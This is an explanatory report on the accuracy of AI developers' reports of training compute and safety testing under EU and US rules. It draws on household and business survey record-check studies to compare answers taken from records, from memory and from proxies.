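# Records versus recall in reports of AI training compute and safety testing

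## What AI developers report and where the figures come from

Companies that train large AI models are regularly asked how much computation the training took and what safety tests they ran before release. The amount of computation can decide which laws apply to a model, and the answer about testing is often the only account outsiders get of what the company checked. The company, or developer (EU law says "provider"), supplies both answers itself. How far anyone can rely on an answer depends partly on whether someone looked it up, worked it out or remembered it.

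*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) includes a *Model Documentation Form*. Developers who sign the code fill in the form and give individual items to the EU's AI Office on request. The form has fields for the "measured or estimated" amount of computation used for training, to at least two significant figures, and the method used to obtain that figure. It also covers the training time in calendar days and in hardware days, the amount of training data, and the energy in megawatt-hours. For safety testing, California's Senate Bill 53, available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

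Suppose a developer receives a letter asking both questions. The engineer who ran the training might copy the answers from the cluster's logs and the folder of test results, which gives a record-based report. If some of the logs are missing, she can work out the compute figure from what survives, such as the number of chips and the length of the run, and assume a value for the rest. The result is a calculated estimate. If she answers from memory that the run used about 2 × 10^25 operations and that the bioweapons tests were in March, she gives a recall-based report. The letter may well go instead to a lawyer or a policy officer, who writes down what he understands the training team to have done. This is a proxy report.

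Real answers mix recorded and assumed figures. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a worked example for a small image model. The Commission took 200,000 chip-hours from the developer's own description of the model, then assumed that the chips had a top speed of 300 trillion operations per second and ran at half of it. The result is about 1.08 × 10^23 operations, just above one of the EU's legal thresholds. Had the chips run at 40 per cent of top speed, the same chip-hours would give 0.86 × 10^23, just below it. An assumption can therefore determine which side of a threshold a model falls on, even when the recorded figures are accurate.

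A regulator who reads "2.4 × 10^25" on a finished form cannot tell from the number which of the four routes produced it, because a figure from a hallway conversation can be written with the same precision as one from a log. The EU form has a line for the method, but California's list of what a developer must publish about its risk assessments has no equivalent.

A developer that has lost its compute log can often calculate a reasonable estimate from other facts about the training run, but it can't calculate which safety tests it ran if those records are lost. Repeating a test on the same version of the model shows how the model behaves now, not what anyone checked before release.

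### Which operations count

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model, under a stated rule about what counts. People easily confuse this total with a chip's speed, which is a rate measured in FLOP per second.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, running for a week. Its rated speed is 312 trillion FLOP per second, so the total is 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. They note that this is a simplification, and it is a fairly large one, because it assumes the chip runs at its rated peak all week. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study of the same title for the Commission's research service, put typical utilisation (the share of peak speed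 that a run achieves) at 20 to 60 per cent for language models. At those rates, the week's total would be about 0.4 to 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP.

Confusing units can also distort compute figures. Some researchers count "multiply-adds", and Sevilla, Ho and Besiroglu (2023) point out in *Please Report Your Compute* that each is worth about two FLOP. Copying a multiply-add count as if it were FLOP therefore roughly halves the reported compute.

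Deciding what counts is harder, because well-informed people disagree about it. For its upper threshold, the European Commission wants the cumulative amount, including the computation used for the main training run (pre-training), later fine-tuning, and generating any private synthetic data (training material that an AI model produced). If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. The Commission excludes failed experiments and the computation used for safety tests. Erben and colleagues, whose study was meant to inform the same policy, recommended leaving out reusable synthetic data, though they acknowledged that the AI Act's recitals list it. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. California counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

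Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1 per cent of pre-training compute in the usual case and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Erben and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 20 per cent of the budget for the post-training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model trained to reason at length. On those numbers, two people working honestly from the same logs could report totals that differ by about a fifth, depending on whether they include fine-tuning and other post-training.

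Safety testing means testing a model for dangerous capabilities, harmful behaviour or failing safeguards, whoever runs the tests. Developers usually publish the results in a system card, a document released with the model that describes its tests and safeguards. California lets developers use a system card for the summaries its law requires.

### What a training run and a safety test leave behind

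A large training run produces records whether or not anyone plans to show them to a regulator. A job scheduler, the program that assigns work to chips, logs when each job started and stopped and how many chips it was assigned, which is enough to calculate the chip-hours. Monitoring software samples how busy the chips were. The software that feeds in the training data can keep a count of tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads text. Electricity meters provide another record, as do the cloud company's invoices if the developer rents its chips.

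Some of these records come closer to measuring compute than others. An invoice covers the hours that the developer paid for, which can include hours when chips sat idle or a run crashed. A power reading measures energy. Records of chip-hours, tokens, money or megawatt-hours don't count operations, so even a careful compute figure based on them usually requires a calculation. Profilers count operations while the code runs, but Sevilla and colleagues found in 2023 that they sometimes overcount or undercount. According to Erben and colleagues, the standard methods can only approximate the correct amount, because driver settings, compilers and the chip's instruction set all affect the count.

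The logs are also unwieldy at this scale. The same study estimates that a piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 chips, and suggests that regulators accept averages instead of a log for every chip. When two jobs share a chip, the utilisation readings do not distinguish between them.

Erben and colleagues think any major developer would have all this to hand, because compute costs too much not to track. That seems reasonable, but they had little to check it against. They concede that AI companies disclose little about their internal processes, and that much of their own guidance draws on limited data and informal discussion with employees. Those employees were presumably relying on recall.

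Developers who have the records also don't always publish a figure. Sevilla and colleagues found that none of the papers that won awards or honourable mentions at three large AI conferences in 2021 stated its training compute unambiguously. The researchers may well have had the logs, but they were not in the habit of calculating a compute figure from them and had few standard tools for doing so.

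A safety test leaves different records: the testers' prompts, transcripts of the model's replies, the scores and scoring rules, an identifier for the exact model version, the dates, and the sign-off of whoever accepted the result. The version matters because developers often continue training a model until shortly before release, so a result from February may not hold for the model that customers get in April. Some testing is less formal, and an expert who spends an afternoon trying to get a model to misbehave may leave little more than a chat history.

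Before outsiders read about a test, someone has scored the transcripts, condensed the scores into a table, and summarized the table in a paragraph of the system card. A system card can therefore be wrong even when the underlying records are excellent, if the person who wrote the paragraph relied on their memory of the table.

### Error, disagreement and deceit

Measurement error is the reported value minus the true value. In an invented example, training a model took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP under the Commission's rule, and five engineers report the figure from memory. In units of 10^25 FLOP, they answer 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, so their errors are −0.4, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 and 0. The average error, −0.2, is the bias, which means that as a group they underestimate the compute. The spread of their answers around the group's average of 0.9 is random scatter. Asking fifty engineers instead of five would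 make the average steadier, but it would still be about 0.9 instead of 1.1. One of the five engineers is exactly right, but a reader couldn't tell that from her answer.

In a survey of thousands of people, random errors largely cancel out in the average, so bias is the main worry. But a regulator gets a single answer from one developer, and that answer contains both random error and bias.

A sixth engineer reads the log correctly and reports 0.98, counting only pre-training and leaving out the 0.12 used for fine-tuning and private synthetic data. Her figure is correct under the rule that Heim and Koessler favour, but 0.12 too low under the Commission's rule. A sentence on the form stating the rule would help her, but reading the log more carefully would not.

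A seventh engineer knows that the answer is 1.1 and writes 0.95. His answer looks the same as an honest mistake, and only evidence of what he knew can distinguish the two. The difference matters under California's law, whose clause on catastrophic risk bars materially false or misleading statements but exempts those that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A court would have to decide whether it is reasonable to answer from memory when the records are a few clicks away.

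The truth about safety tests is partly a list, so a report can also err by omitting a test that took place, including one that never did, or attaching the right score to the wrong version of the model. Bias and scatter still apply. If a team tends to forget the tests that went badly, its reports will err in the same direction every time, which is bias in the same sense as with the five engineers.

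### Where the legal lines fall

The invented model's training compute is near 10^25 FLOP because that is the higher of the EU's two compute thresholds. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, a model probably counts as "general-purpose" if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers of general-purpose models have documentation duties. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities and so poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the higher threshold to 10^26 FLOP, but it was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, as given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*.

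California sets its compute threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" and requires developers above it with annual revenue over $500 million to publish summaries of risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act originally combined 10^26 operations with a compute cost of more than $100 million, but the final version adopts California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

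The answer to the letter's first question partly determines whether the developer must answer the second. The five engineers' average of 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP would wrongly put their model below the EU's upper threshold. Their average is too low by about 22 per cent of the figure they reported, which is within the 30 per cent margin that the Commission allows for estimates. When a model is further from a threshold, a much larger error can make no legal difference. A developer whose model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP could understate the figure by a factor of ten and the model would still be correctly placed above both EU thresholds, though it would wrongly fall below California's.

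No study appears to have asked AI developers for the same facts twice, once from memory and once from their records, and compared the answers. Research on surveys of households and businesses can partly substitute, since those investigators had both the respondents' answers and the matching records.

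## Household surveys checked against official records

A record check study compares people's survey answers with records someone else kept of the same facts, such as a welfare office's list of payments. The researchers match each person to their entry in the records and treat any difference between the answer and the entry as error.

The US Census Bureau has checked its Survey of Income and Program Participation (SIPP) against official records. SIPP interviewers traditionally visited households every four months and asked what money each adult had received in each month since the last visit. Marquis and Moore (1990), in *Measurement Errors in SIPP Program Reports*, compared the first two interviews of the 1984 panel with the payment files of eight benefit programmes in Florida, New York, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. A computer matched people by details such as name, address, date of birth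 and social security number.

They checked everyone they could match, including people who said they received nothing. Researchers who check only the people who claim a benefit will find false claims but no omissions, and researchers who interview only the people on the agency's list will find the reverse. Moore, Marquis and Bogen (1996), in *The SIPP Cognitive Research Evaluation Experiment*, set out one typical month of answers about Social Security, the main federal pension programme:

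| | In the agency's file | Not in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Said they received it | 1,363 | 90 |
| Said they did not | 76 | 6,021 |

Of the 1,439 people who received Social Security, 76 didn't report it, an underreporting rate of 5.3 per cent. Of the 6,111 who did not receive it, 90 said they did, an overreporting rate of 1.5 per cent. Although 166 people gave wrong answers, the two kinds of error nearly cancelled, so the survey's estimate of the share of people receiving Social Security was 19.2 per cent, against a true 19.1.

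Across the eight programmes, only 0.2 to 2.3 per cent of all answers were wrong. This makes the respondents look more accurate than they were, because few people in the sample received any given benefit, and the rest could easily answer "no" correctly. The underreporting rate is more useful here because it covers only people who had something to report, and a developer that has just trained a model is always in that position.

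### When the file or the match is wrong

The method assumes the official records are correct, and sometimes they aren't. Marquis and Moore dropped New York from their analysis of the four state-run programmes because they doubted some of the data in its files. In a companion paper, *SIPP Record Check Results* (1990), they counted 109 uncertain matches for Social Security and 64 for unemployment insurance, although each interview covered only a little over 200 people with unemployment benefits. If the computer matches a relative's payments to someone who received nothing, her correct "no" counts as an omission.

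Tax returns also omit some income. Eggleston and Reeder (2017), in *Does Encouraging Record Use for Financial Assets Improve Data Accuracy?*, linked later SIPP interviews to federal tax returns and found that 25 per cent of single people and couples reported interest income in the survey but none on their return. Most of the mismatches involved small sums. Among people who reported $20 in interest in the survey, only 41 per cent had any interest on their return, compared with 78 per cent of those who reported $300. Banks don't have to issue a tax form for interest of $10 or less, so many of these people probably forgot to report it on their return. A researcher who assumed the returns were correct would conclude that a quarter of the sample had reported interest in the survey that they never earned.

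A developer's computing logs could mislead a checker in the same way. Somebody has to decide which of thousands of jobs belonged to the model in question, and a mistake in that matching would look like an error in the developer's report.

### The benefits people did not mention

In the 1984 data, people failed to report about a quarter of the months in which they received Food Stamps, Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC, a cash welfare programme) or Supplemental Security Income (SSI, a benefit for poor people who are old or disabled). For unemployment insurance, the share was almost 40 per cent.

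Moore and colleagues gave those figures in 1996. In the earlier analysis, Marquis and Moore had put the AFDC rate at about half. They had also found 30 people in Pennsylvania who apparently received AFDC but called it General Welfare, the name of a different programme. For 73 per cent of them, the dates and amounts agreed closely. The 30 made up more than a quarter of the 110 or so AFDC recipients in the sample, so counting them as correct would explain most of the difference between the two figures. These people remembered the money but named the wrong programme, and whether that is an error depends on what the survey is for.

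Fading memory does not seem to explain the remaining omissions. If it did, people should have left out more from four months ago than from last month. Marquis and Moore found a clear difference only for unemployment insurance, and even there the omission rate for the most recent month was among the highest of any programme. They also ran a small experiment in which they asked a tenth of the Census Bureau's headquarters staff to recall their holiday and sick leave over the past three or six months, and over a calendar year that had ended nine months before. Staff made many errors when compared with the bureau's leave records, but the length of time made no difference for holiday, and for sick leave only the calendar year was slightly worse.

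On this evidence they ruled out memory decay as a major cause. People still failed to report things, but about as often for last month as for four months ago. Most of the evidence covers only those four months, while a developer might have to report on a training run that ended a year or more ago.

Census staff sat in on interviews and asked people how they arrived at their answers. Many had used a rule of thumb to cover the four months quickly, instead of remembering each payment or looking for the paperwork. Such rules don't necessarily bias the average, because the figures can be too high as easily as too low, but they hide the months when something changed.

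### Pressing households to use their records

Moore and colleagues designed a new interview to stop people relying on rules of thumb, and tested it in a midwestern city in 1992 and 1993. They took names from the files of the same four benefit programmes and one large employer, so everyone on the list had something to report. They randomly assigned 810 addresses to the new interview and 810 to the standard one, and planned to interview most of the households twice, four months apart.

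In the standard interview, the interviewer had to mention records only once, at the start. In the new one, she asked for the records behind each source of income, waited while people looked for them, and offered to phone or come back if something was missing. She also left a folder for the next four months' paperwork. Household members could also answer as a group, they listed their income in any order before the interviewer went through a checklist, and they reported each payment separately. The researchers admitted to a "kitchen sink" approach of changing many things at once, so there is some doubt about the effect of each change.

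People did get out their records. At the first interview, more than 70 per cent of households consulted at least one, and at the second about 85 per cent did, against 25 and 22 per cent in the standard interview. The results, checked against the agencies' and the employer's files, were:

| | Months not reported, new interview | Months not reported, standard | Amounts within 5% of the file at the second interview, new | Amounts within 5% of the file at the second interview, standard |
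|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFDC | 12% | 10% | 87% | 72% |
| Food Stamps | 17% | 12% | 83% | 63% |
| SSI | 13% | 8% | 84% | 68% |
| Unemployment insurance | 41% | 44% | 61% | 19% |
| Wages | 11% | 4% | 77% | 76% |

For AFDC, Food Stamps and SSI, the new interview raised the share of correct amounts by 15 to 20 percentage points, but only at the second interview, when people had had four months to save their paperwork and some practice in reading it. At the first interview, the two groups were within three points of each other on these benefits. The large difference for unemployment insurance is based on nine people in one group and eight in the other.

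The researchers had hoped to cut unreported months by a quarter. None of the differences in those columns is statistically significant, and most are in the wrong direction. People in the standard interview also omitted far fewer months of AFDC, Food Stamps and SSI than people had in 1984, for reasons that remain unclear, so there was less to improve. But there was still plenty of room to improve reporting of unemployment insurance, and its omission rate hardly changed.

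This is because most unreported months came from people who never mentioned the benefit. In the new interview, they accounted for 58 to 89 per cent of those months, depending on the benefit. Someone who says she gets Food Stamps can fetch the letter and read off the amount. But if someone doesn't mention Food Stamps, the interviewer has no reason to ask for the letter. People who would rather keep income private also won't report it just because they have a letter.

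Unemployment insurance may be reported least accurately because people receive it briefly and irregularly. Moore and colleagues also considered whether some people hid benefits they had claimed while working, but people who left out their unemployment benefits were no more likely than other recipients to report income from a job.

Asking about income sources by name seems to recover more omitted items than asking for paperwork does. Without prompting, people at the first interview listed 93 per cent of the AFDC income they eventually reported, but only 37 per cent of the Food Stamps. The interviewer had asked about "income, pay, and other money", and presumably many people didn't think of Food Stamps as money. The rest came up when the interviewer went through a list of income sources. The list didn't give the new interview an advantage over the standard one, perhaps because the standard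 one also asks about income sources from a script.

Even among people in the new interview who used records, 10 to 14 per cent of the AFDC, Food Stamps and SSI amounts were off by more than 5 per cent at the second interview. That may overstate the error in the records, because the researchers counted people as record users if they had consulted a record for that income at either interview.

The new interview also took about an hour and a half instead of an hour, and cost more than twice as much per household. Over the two rounds it lost about 27 per cent of eligible households, compared with 8 per cent for the standard interview. Inexperienced interviewers probably caused some of that loss. The researchers had hired them because they expected experienced interviewers to find the new priorities hard to adopt. They concluded that the better amounts didn't justify the extra expense.

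### Whether records help or careful people use them

In ordinary SIPP interviews, people choose whether to consult records. Eggleston and Reeder used SIPP panels from 2001 to 2014 to compare record users with everyone else, measuring the gap between the interest, dividends and rent that people reported in the survey and on their tax returns. They included only people with a positive amount in both, so their results concern the accuracy of amounts and can't show whether records reduce omissions.

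A few of the gaps were very large, so the two researchers worked with ln(x + √(x² + 1)), where x is the gap in dollars. This behaves like an ordinary logarithm for most values but is also defined when the gap is zero. For interest, the coefficient on record use was −0.257. Since e^−0.257 is about 0.77, record users had a gap about 23 per cent smaller than similar people who didn't use records. At the median, that would cut the gap from $181 to $140. Across the three kinds of income, the reduction ranged from 19 to 43 per cent and was largest for rent.

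People who fetch their bank statements may be careful and would have answered well anyway. To allow for this, Eggleston and Reeder recorded each person's average time per question, the share of financial questions they left unanswered, and how heavily they rounded. The rounding score is the number of zeros at the end of an answer divided by the number there could have been, so $1,034 scores 0 and $1,000 scores 1. They also allowed for the interviewer's own pace. These measures existed only for the 2014 panel, so Eggleston and Reeder reran the analysis on that panel with and without them.

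These controls lowered the estimates for record use, although the paper's introduction says they had no effect. With the controls, the reduction in the gap fell from 27 to 17 per cent for interest, from 40 to 28 per cent for dividends, and from 57 to 44 per cent for rent. A good part of the apparent benefit therefore seems to come from the kind of person who uses records, though what remains is still substantial. Eggleston and Reeder (2018), in slides also titled *Does Encouraging Record Use for Financial Assets Improve Data Accuracy?*, gave revised figures for the 2014 panel, with a reduction of 21 to 43 per cent after the controls. The controls may still miss something, for example when a person answers most of the interview carefully but is bored by questions about assets.

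In the 2017 paper, record users spent about four extra seconds on each asset question, which made the whole interview only 2.6 per cent longer (revised to 2.2 per cent). Asking people to look at a record they have nearby evidently takes much less effort than insisting on a complete set, as the 1992 interviewers had to.

A randomised experiment deals more directly with the problem that careful people may be more likely to consult their records, because chance decides who is encouraged to do so. Eggleston and Reeder describe one that Maynes ran in 1968 with credit union members who had savings accounts and loans there. He told some of them to consult their records before filling in a mail survey, then checked the answers against the credit union's accounts. The members he had instructed gave more accurate figures, but the average and spread of the reported amounts were much the same in both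 groups. A researcher who wanted only the average would have gained little from the instruction, but a regulator with a single developer's answer needs that answer to be accurate.

Two later experiments found no such benefit. Couper and colleagues (2013), in *Encouraging record use for financial asset questions in a web survey*, prompted people to look at their records during an online survey. The share who said they used records rose from 39 to 47 per cent, but there was no statistically significant reduction in rounding. When the researchers put the request in the mailed invitation instead, 77 per cent of people responded, compared with 80 per cent without it. Murphy and colleagues (2015), in *Financial Record Checking in Surveys*, encouraged half the people in a phone and in-person survey to check their records. Record use rose by 7 percentage points, but the precision of the answers did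 not change.

Neither experiment had much chance of detecting a benefit. Both teams judged precision largely by whether answers were rounded, but a person can read $10,012 from a statement and say "ten thousand", or confidently misremember an exact figure. More importantly, the prompts persuaded few extra people to use records. If using records reduces a person's error by 25 per cent, and a prompt persuades an extra 8 people in every 100 to use them, the average error in the group falls by only about 2 per cent. Eggleston and Reeder estimated the statistical power of these experiments at around 10 per cent, so if the benefit is real, an experiment of this size would detect it about one time in ten.

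The 1992 experiment is better evidence than Maynes or the tax comparison because it raised record use by more than 40 percentage points and checked the answers against files. There are doubts about its bundle of changes, but all three indicate that using records makes reported amounts more accurate.

### Answering for someone else

SIPP collects many proxy reports because it lets one adult answer for another who is out. In the first interview of the 1984 panel, people answering for themselves left out 41 per cent of their months on unemployment insurance, and proxies left out 54 per cent. The rates were 25 and 36 per cent for Food Stamps, and 47 and 77 per cent for AFDC (these come from the earlier analysis, before allowing for the mix-up in Pennsylvania). Proxies did slightly better for SSI. People answering for themselves also falsely reported receiving Social Security more often than proxies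 did, at 1.8 against 0.9 per cent.

Proxies omitted more than people answering for themselves in six of the eight programmes at both interviews, but the difference was statistically significant both times only for AFDC. Marquis and Moore concluded that proxy answers weren't a major cause of the survey's errors. That follows mostly from how badly people did when answering for themselves. For unemployment insurance, if every proxy had answered as well as they did, the overall omission rate would have fallen only from about 45 to 41 per cent.

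The same data can't show that proxies answer as accurately as the person concerned. There were only 22 proxies for AFDC in the first interview and 36 for Food Stamps, and in such small groups even a large difference can fail to reach significance. The proxies also weren't assigned at random, but answered because they were the ones at home.

Eggleston and Reeder used a far larger sample and found that, for interest and dividends, the gap between the survey and the tax return was about the same whether people answered for themselves or a proxy answered for them. For rent, the gap was about 25 per cent larger with a proxy.

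All these proxies lived with the person they answered for and could often see the cheques arrive. A lawyer or policy officer who answers for a training team may know much less about what happened, or may have better access to the files.

### Whether there is a record to look at

People can consult only the records they have. For *Availability of Respondent Provided Financial Records to Supplement Self-Reports of Household Expenditures* (2016), Geisen, Lau and colleagues asked 115 people in North Carolina and the Washington area what they had spent over three months, then came back four to seven days later and asked for proof. The respondents found a receipt, bill or statement for 36 per cent of the purchases and payments they had reported (1,082 of 3,039). They were volunteers paid $100 for the two interviews, so a less willing group might well have found records for a smaller share.

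Records were more common for recent and expensive purchases. People had them for 46 per cent of spending from the current or previous month and 38 per cent of spending from two or three months back. They told interviewers they didn't keep receipts for cheap things or things they didn't plan to return. Regular bills such as rent and phone charges were easier to document because people could often find them online, even if they hadn't chosen to save them.

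Where there was a record, only 30 per cent of the remembered amounts matched it exactly. The typical error was about 30 per cent of the cost, and people guessed too high as often as too low. The second interview covered only purchases that people had mentioned in the first, so the comparison can't show how many they forgot.

### What carries over to AI developers

Asking a developer how much compute it used to train a model is like asking a household how much it received from a benefit. The developer knows that it trained the model, but someone who checks the logs should get closer to the true figure than someone who relies on memory. The percentages from household surveys don't apply to training compute, because remembering a phone bill is very different from remembering a count of 10^25 operations, but checking records seems likely to improve accuracy here too.

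Records are less help with listing the safety tests. An engineer can use a folder of results to give the right score for a test she remembers, but she won't come across one that a contractor or another team ran unless she looks through the whole folder. If the comparison with unemployment insurance holds, the tests most likely to be left out are short, one-off exercises, such as an expert's informal afternoon with the model. A form that lists specific kinds of testing might recover some of these, as the list of income sources did with Food Stamps. Unlike in a household, knowledge of what happened in a company is spread across departments, so the person who fills in the form may never have known about the missing test.

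## How companies answer surveys from records, memory and colleagues

In a household survey, the person who answers has usually received the benefit or lives with someone who did. A survey sent to a company may reach someone who knows nothing about its subject, even when the company as a whole has all the information. Edwards and DesRoches, in *Data Collection Methods in Establishment Surveys*, write that a company's memory may be shared unequally among its staff, with much of it stored in records. The best person to ask depends on the topic. It might be the building manager for a building's energy use, or the nurse who monitors quality in a nursing home. The EU's documentation form covers compute, energy and training data, so probably no single person at a developer could fill it in well.

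In an establishment survey, a business answers questions about itself. The survey agency can address the form to a particular job title, but the company decides who answers, and a form meant for the owner may end up with an assistant. If the assistant leaves a question blank, the agency can't easily tell whether the company lacks the information or a colleague has it. All the answers are in a sense proxy reports, because a person has to answer for the company.

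### From the first record to the finished form

Researchers who study household surveys usually divide answering into four steps, following a model that Tourangeau published in 1984. The respondent understands the question, retrieves the information, judges whether it fits, and gives an answer. Willimack and Nichols (2010), in *A Hybrid Response Process Model for Business Surveys*, added three steps before these and one after them, to cover what happens in the rest of the company:

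1. Staff record the facts, or remember them.
2. The company chooses who will answer.
3. That person and their managers decide how much priority the request gets.
4. The respondent works out what the question means.
5. The respondent gets the information from memory, records or colleagues.
6. The respondent judges whether it is good enough.
7. The respondent fills in the form.
8. Someone with authority checks the answer and releases it.

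The model comes from visits to large American companies in 1998 and 1999. The researchers, who worked for the US Census Bureau, approached 37 of the country's 1,100 largest employers and visited 30. At each company they talked for about three hours or more, usually with two to six of the people who fill in government forms, and didn't use a fixed questionnaire. They chose the companies by judgement, to cover a range of industries, so the findings can't be used to estimate percentages for businesses in general. A senior Census Bureau executive also came along, which may have encouraged staff to describe their work at its most conscientious.

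The companies kept records to run the business, satisfy regulators and follow accounting standards. If a statistician's question served none of these purposes, they sometimes had no recorded answer. Many respondents had no record of which county each of their sites was in. Communications, finance and transport companies didn't divide their revenue among individual sites, because managers had no use for the figures.

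Most of the people who filled in the forms were accountants, generally well trained and keen to do the job well. Many had been in the post for two years or less, and the Bureau rarely found the same person handling consecutive economic censuses, which are five years apart. Some companies gave the form to whoever had done it before, and others gave it to a new employee as a training exercise. To cope with the turnover, nearly all of them kept work papers showing how they had reached each figure. For repeated surveys, everyone used the previous form as a guide, which keeps the method constant but also repeats any mistakes.

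The staff ranked census forms fifth out of six priorities, after requests from management and investors, filings with the tax and securities authorities, periodic accounts, and other regulatory requirements. They pointed out that a census form brings in no revenue and carries no penalty. A regulator's request for training compute figures would probably rank higher, at least where the law sets fines.

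Respondents often had to guess what a question covered. They looked at the name on the mailing label to decide which part of the company to report on, and when two companies had merged but the label named only one, they left out the other. The Census Bureau uses "establishment" to mean a single place of business, but some respondents took it to mean a whole division. When the accountants were unsure about a financial term, they assumed it had its usual accounting meaning, and they were mostly right. AI engineers have no equally settled definition of training compute.

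To find the information, respondents had to know that a record existed, have access to it, and be able to extract the figure. Those who lacked access asked colleagues, usually by phone or email and in their own words, so the colleagues answered a paraphrase of the question without seeing the official definition.

Staff said that they estimated only when their records lacked the detail the Bureau wanted, for example by dividing revenue among sites in proportion to payroll. The researchers couldn't confirm this because they didn't check any forms against the books. Before a form went out, a senior person often compared it with the company's published figures, so that outsiders would see consistent numbers. That check can catch slips, but it will miss a wrong figure that the company has already published.

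### An invented example: one compute figure

The following example applies the eight steps to an imaginary AI developer. Willimack and Nichols did not study AI companies.

The developer's model is the one from the earlier example of the five engineers. Its compute totals 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP under the European Commission's rule, of which the main training run used 0.98 × 10^25. The EU's AI Office writes to the developer to ask for the total.

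The records exist, but they are in two places (step 1). The main cluster's scheduler logged 6.8 million chip-hours for the training run, because the finance team charges each department for the chips it uses. Fine-tuning and synthetic data generation ran on another cluster, under the data team's budget. The legal department gives the letter to a compliance officer who joined after the training ended (step 2). A product launch is taking up most of her week, so she has one afternoon for the letter (step 3).

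She takes "training" to mean the main run, because that is how her colleagues use the word (step 4). She sends an engineer a message asking for "GPU hours for the big run". He looks them up correctly, and adds that the chips have a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and ran at 40 per cent of it, according to the monitoring software (step 5). She multiplies:

6.8 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.40 ≈ 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP

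She finds the result plausible (step 6) and writes it on the form to two significant figures (step 7). The company's top lawyer compares it with the model's technical report, where the researchers gave the same figure for the main run, and approves it (step 8).

The answer is about 11 per cent too low, which puts the model just below the EU's upper threshold instead of just above it. The compliance officer misunderstood what the question covered and passed the misunderstanding on in her short message. Everything the engineer looked up was correct, and nobody relied on memory. The lawyer missed the error because the published figure left out the same work. If the form had had separate lines for fine-tuning and synthetic data, the compliance officer would probably have gone to the data team. Without those lines, whoever takes over her job next year may follow her spreadsheet and repeat the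 error.

### Figures in the wrong categories

The Census Bureau later studied record-keeping at medium-sized companies. Cidade, Willimack and colleagues (2021), in *Expanding Record-Keeping Study Methodology to Assess Structure and Availability of Data*, interviewed 28 companies in person in 2019 and 30 more remotely in early 2021. All had several sites and worked in at least two sectors. In the second round, respondents sorted cards into four coloured boxes to show how easily they could find various figures. Green generally meant that they could run an existing report, and yellow that they would have to adapt one or ask for some help. Orange meant a bigger search involving other people or systems, and red meant that they couldn't get the figure at all. For revenue in 2019, the 30 companies answered as follows:

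| Revenue for | Green | Yellow | Orange | Red | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole company | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Each site | 15 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Each line of business | 13 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Each state | 13 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Each general industry code | 9 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| Each specific industry code | 6 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 6 |

Almost every company had its total revenue readily available, but only six could as easily break it down by the government's most detailed industry codes, which separate dog and cat food from other animal food. Only two said they could not get this information. Most of the others had the sales figures but had organised them differently.

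In the first round, nearly all the companies said a Census Bureau form took more than one person to complete. They were also uncomfortable deciding how to adapt their figures to fit the questions. The researchers recorded how hard people expected a search to be but didn't ask them to do one, so some of the green cards may reflect optimistic estimates.

A developer can probably find the total chip-hours on a cluster as easily as these companies found their total revenue. The compute for one model is more like revenue by industry code, because a regulator defined what counts and the developer's labels on its computing jobs may not match that definition. The definition includes compute used to make synthetic data for the model and leaves out failed experiments.

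Agencies have occasionally solved this problem by influencing what companies' records contain. Willimack and Nichols mention that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics persuaded developers of payroll software to build in the data it collects. The equivalent for AI would be a job scheduler with fields for the model and the job's purpose, which engineers would fill in when they start the job instead of a year later.

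### Two counts of the same employees

American businesses report their headcount to the government in two ways. They file a quarterly tax report for unemployment insurance, which includes the headcount for each of the three months, and a sample of them also answers a monthly Bureau of Labor Statistics survey. Both count everyone who worked or received pay during the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. Even so, between March 2003 and March 2007 the national totals differed by as much as a million jobs out of roughly 110 million.

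Groen (2012), in *Sources of Error in Survey and Administrative Data*, investigated the gap for BLS. He allowed for errors in both sources. BLS draws its survey sample from the tax file, so he could recalculate the survey's estimate using the tax figures for exactly the same workplaces. By changing one thing at a time, he divided the gap into four parts:

tax total − survey total = coverage error + sampling error + nonresponse error + reporting differences

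Coverage error arises because businesses open and close after BLS has drawn the sample. Sampling error comes from surveying only some businesses, and nonresponse error from those that don't answer. To measure reporting differences, Groen took the businesses that did answer, made one estimate from their tax figures and another from their survey answers, and subtracted the second from the first. On average, the four parts accounted for these shares of the gap:

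| | Number of jobs | Monthly change in jobs | Quarterly change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage error | 59% | 10% | 41% |
| Sampling error | 10% | 4% | 0% |
| Nonresponse error | −17% | 10% | 32% |
| Reporting differences | 48% | 75% | 27% |

The negative share means that nonresponse made the gap smaller. Reporting differences accounted for about half the gap in the number of jobs, although the share varied a lot from month to month. Some of these differences may come from linking a workplace to the wrong tax record, which also affected the household record checks.

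The two headcounts differed by an average of 6.4 employees at the about 241,000 workplaces that Groen could match. But the national totals never differed by more than about 1 per cent, so many of these differences must have cancelled out.

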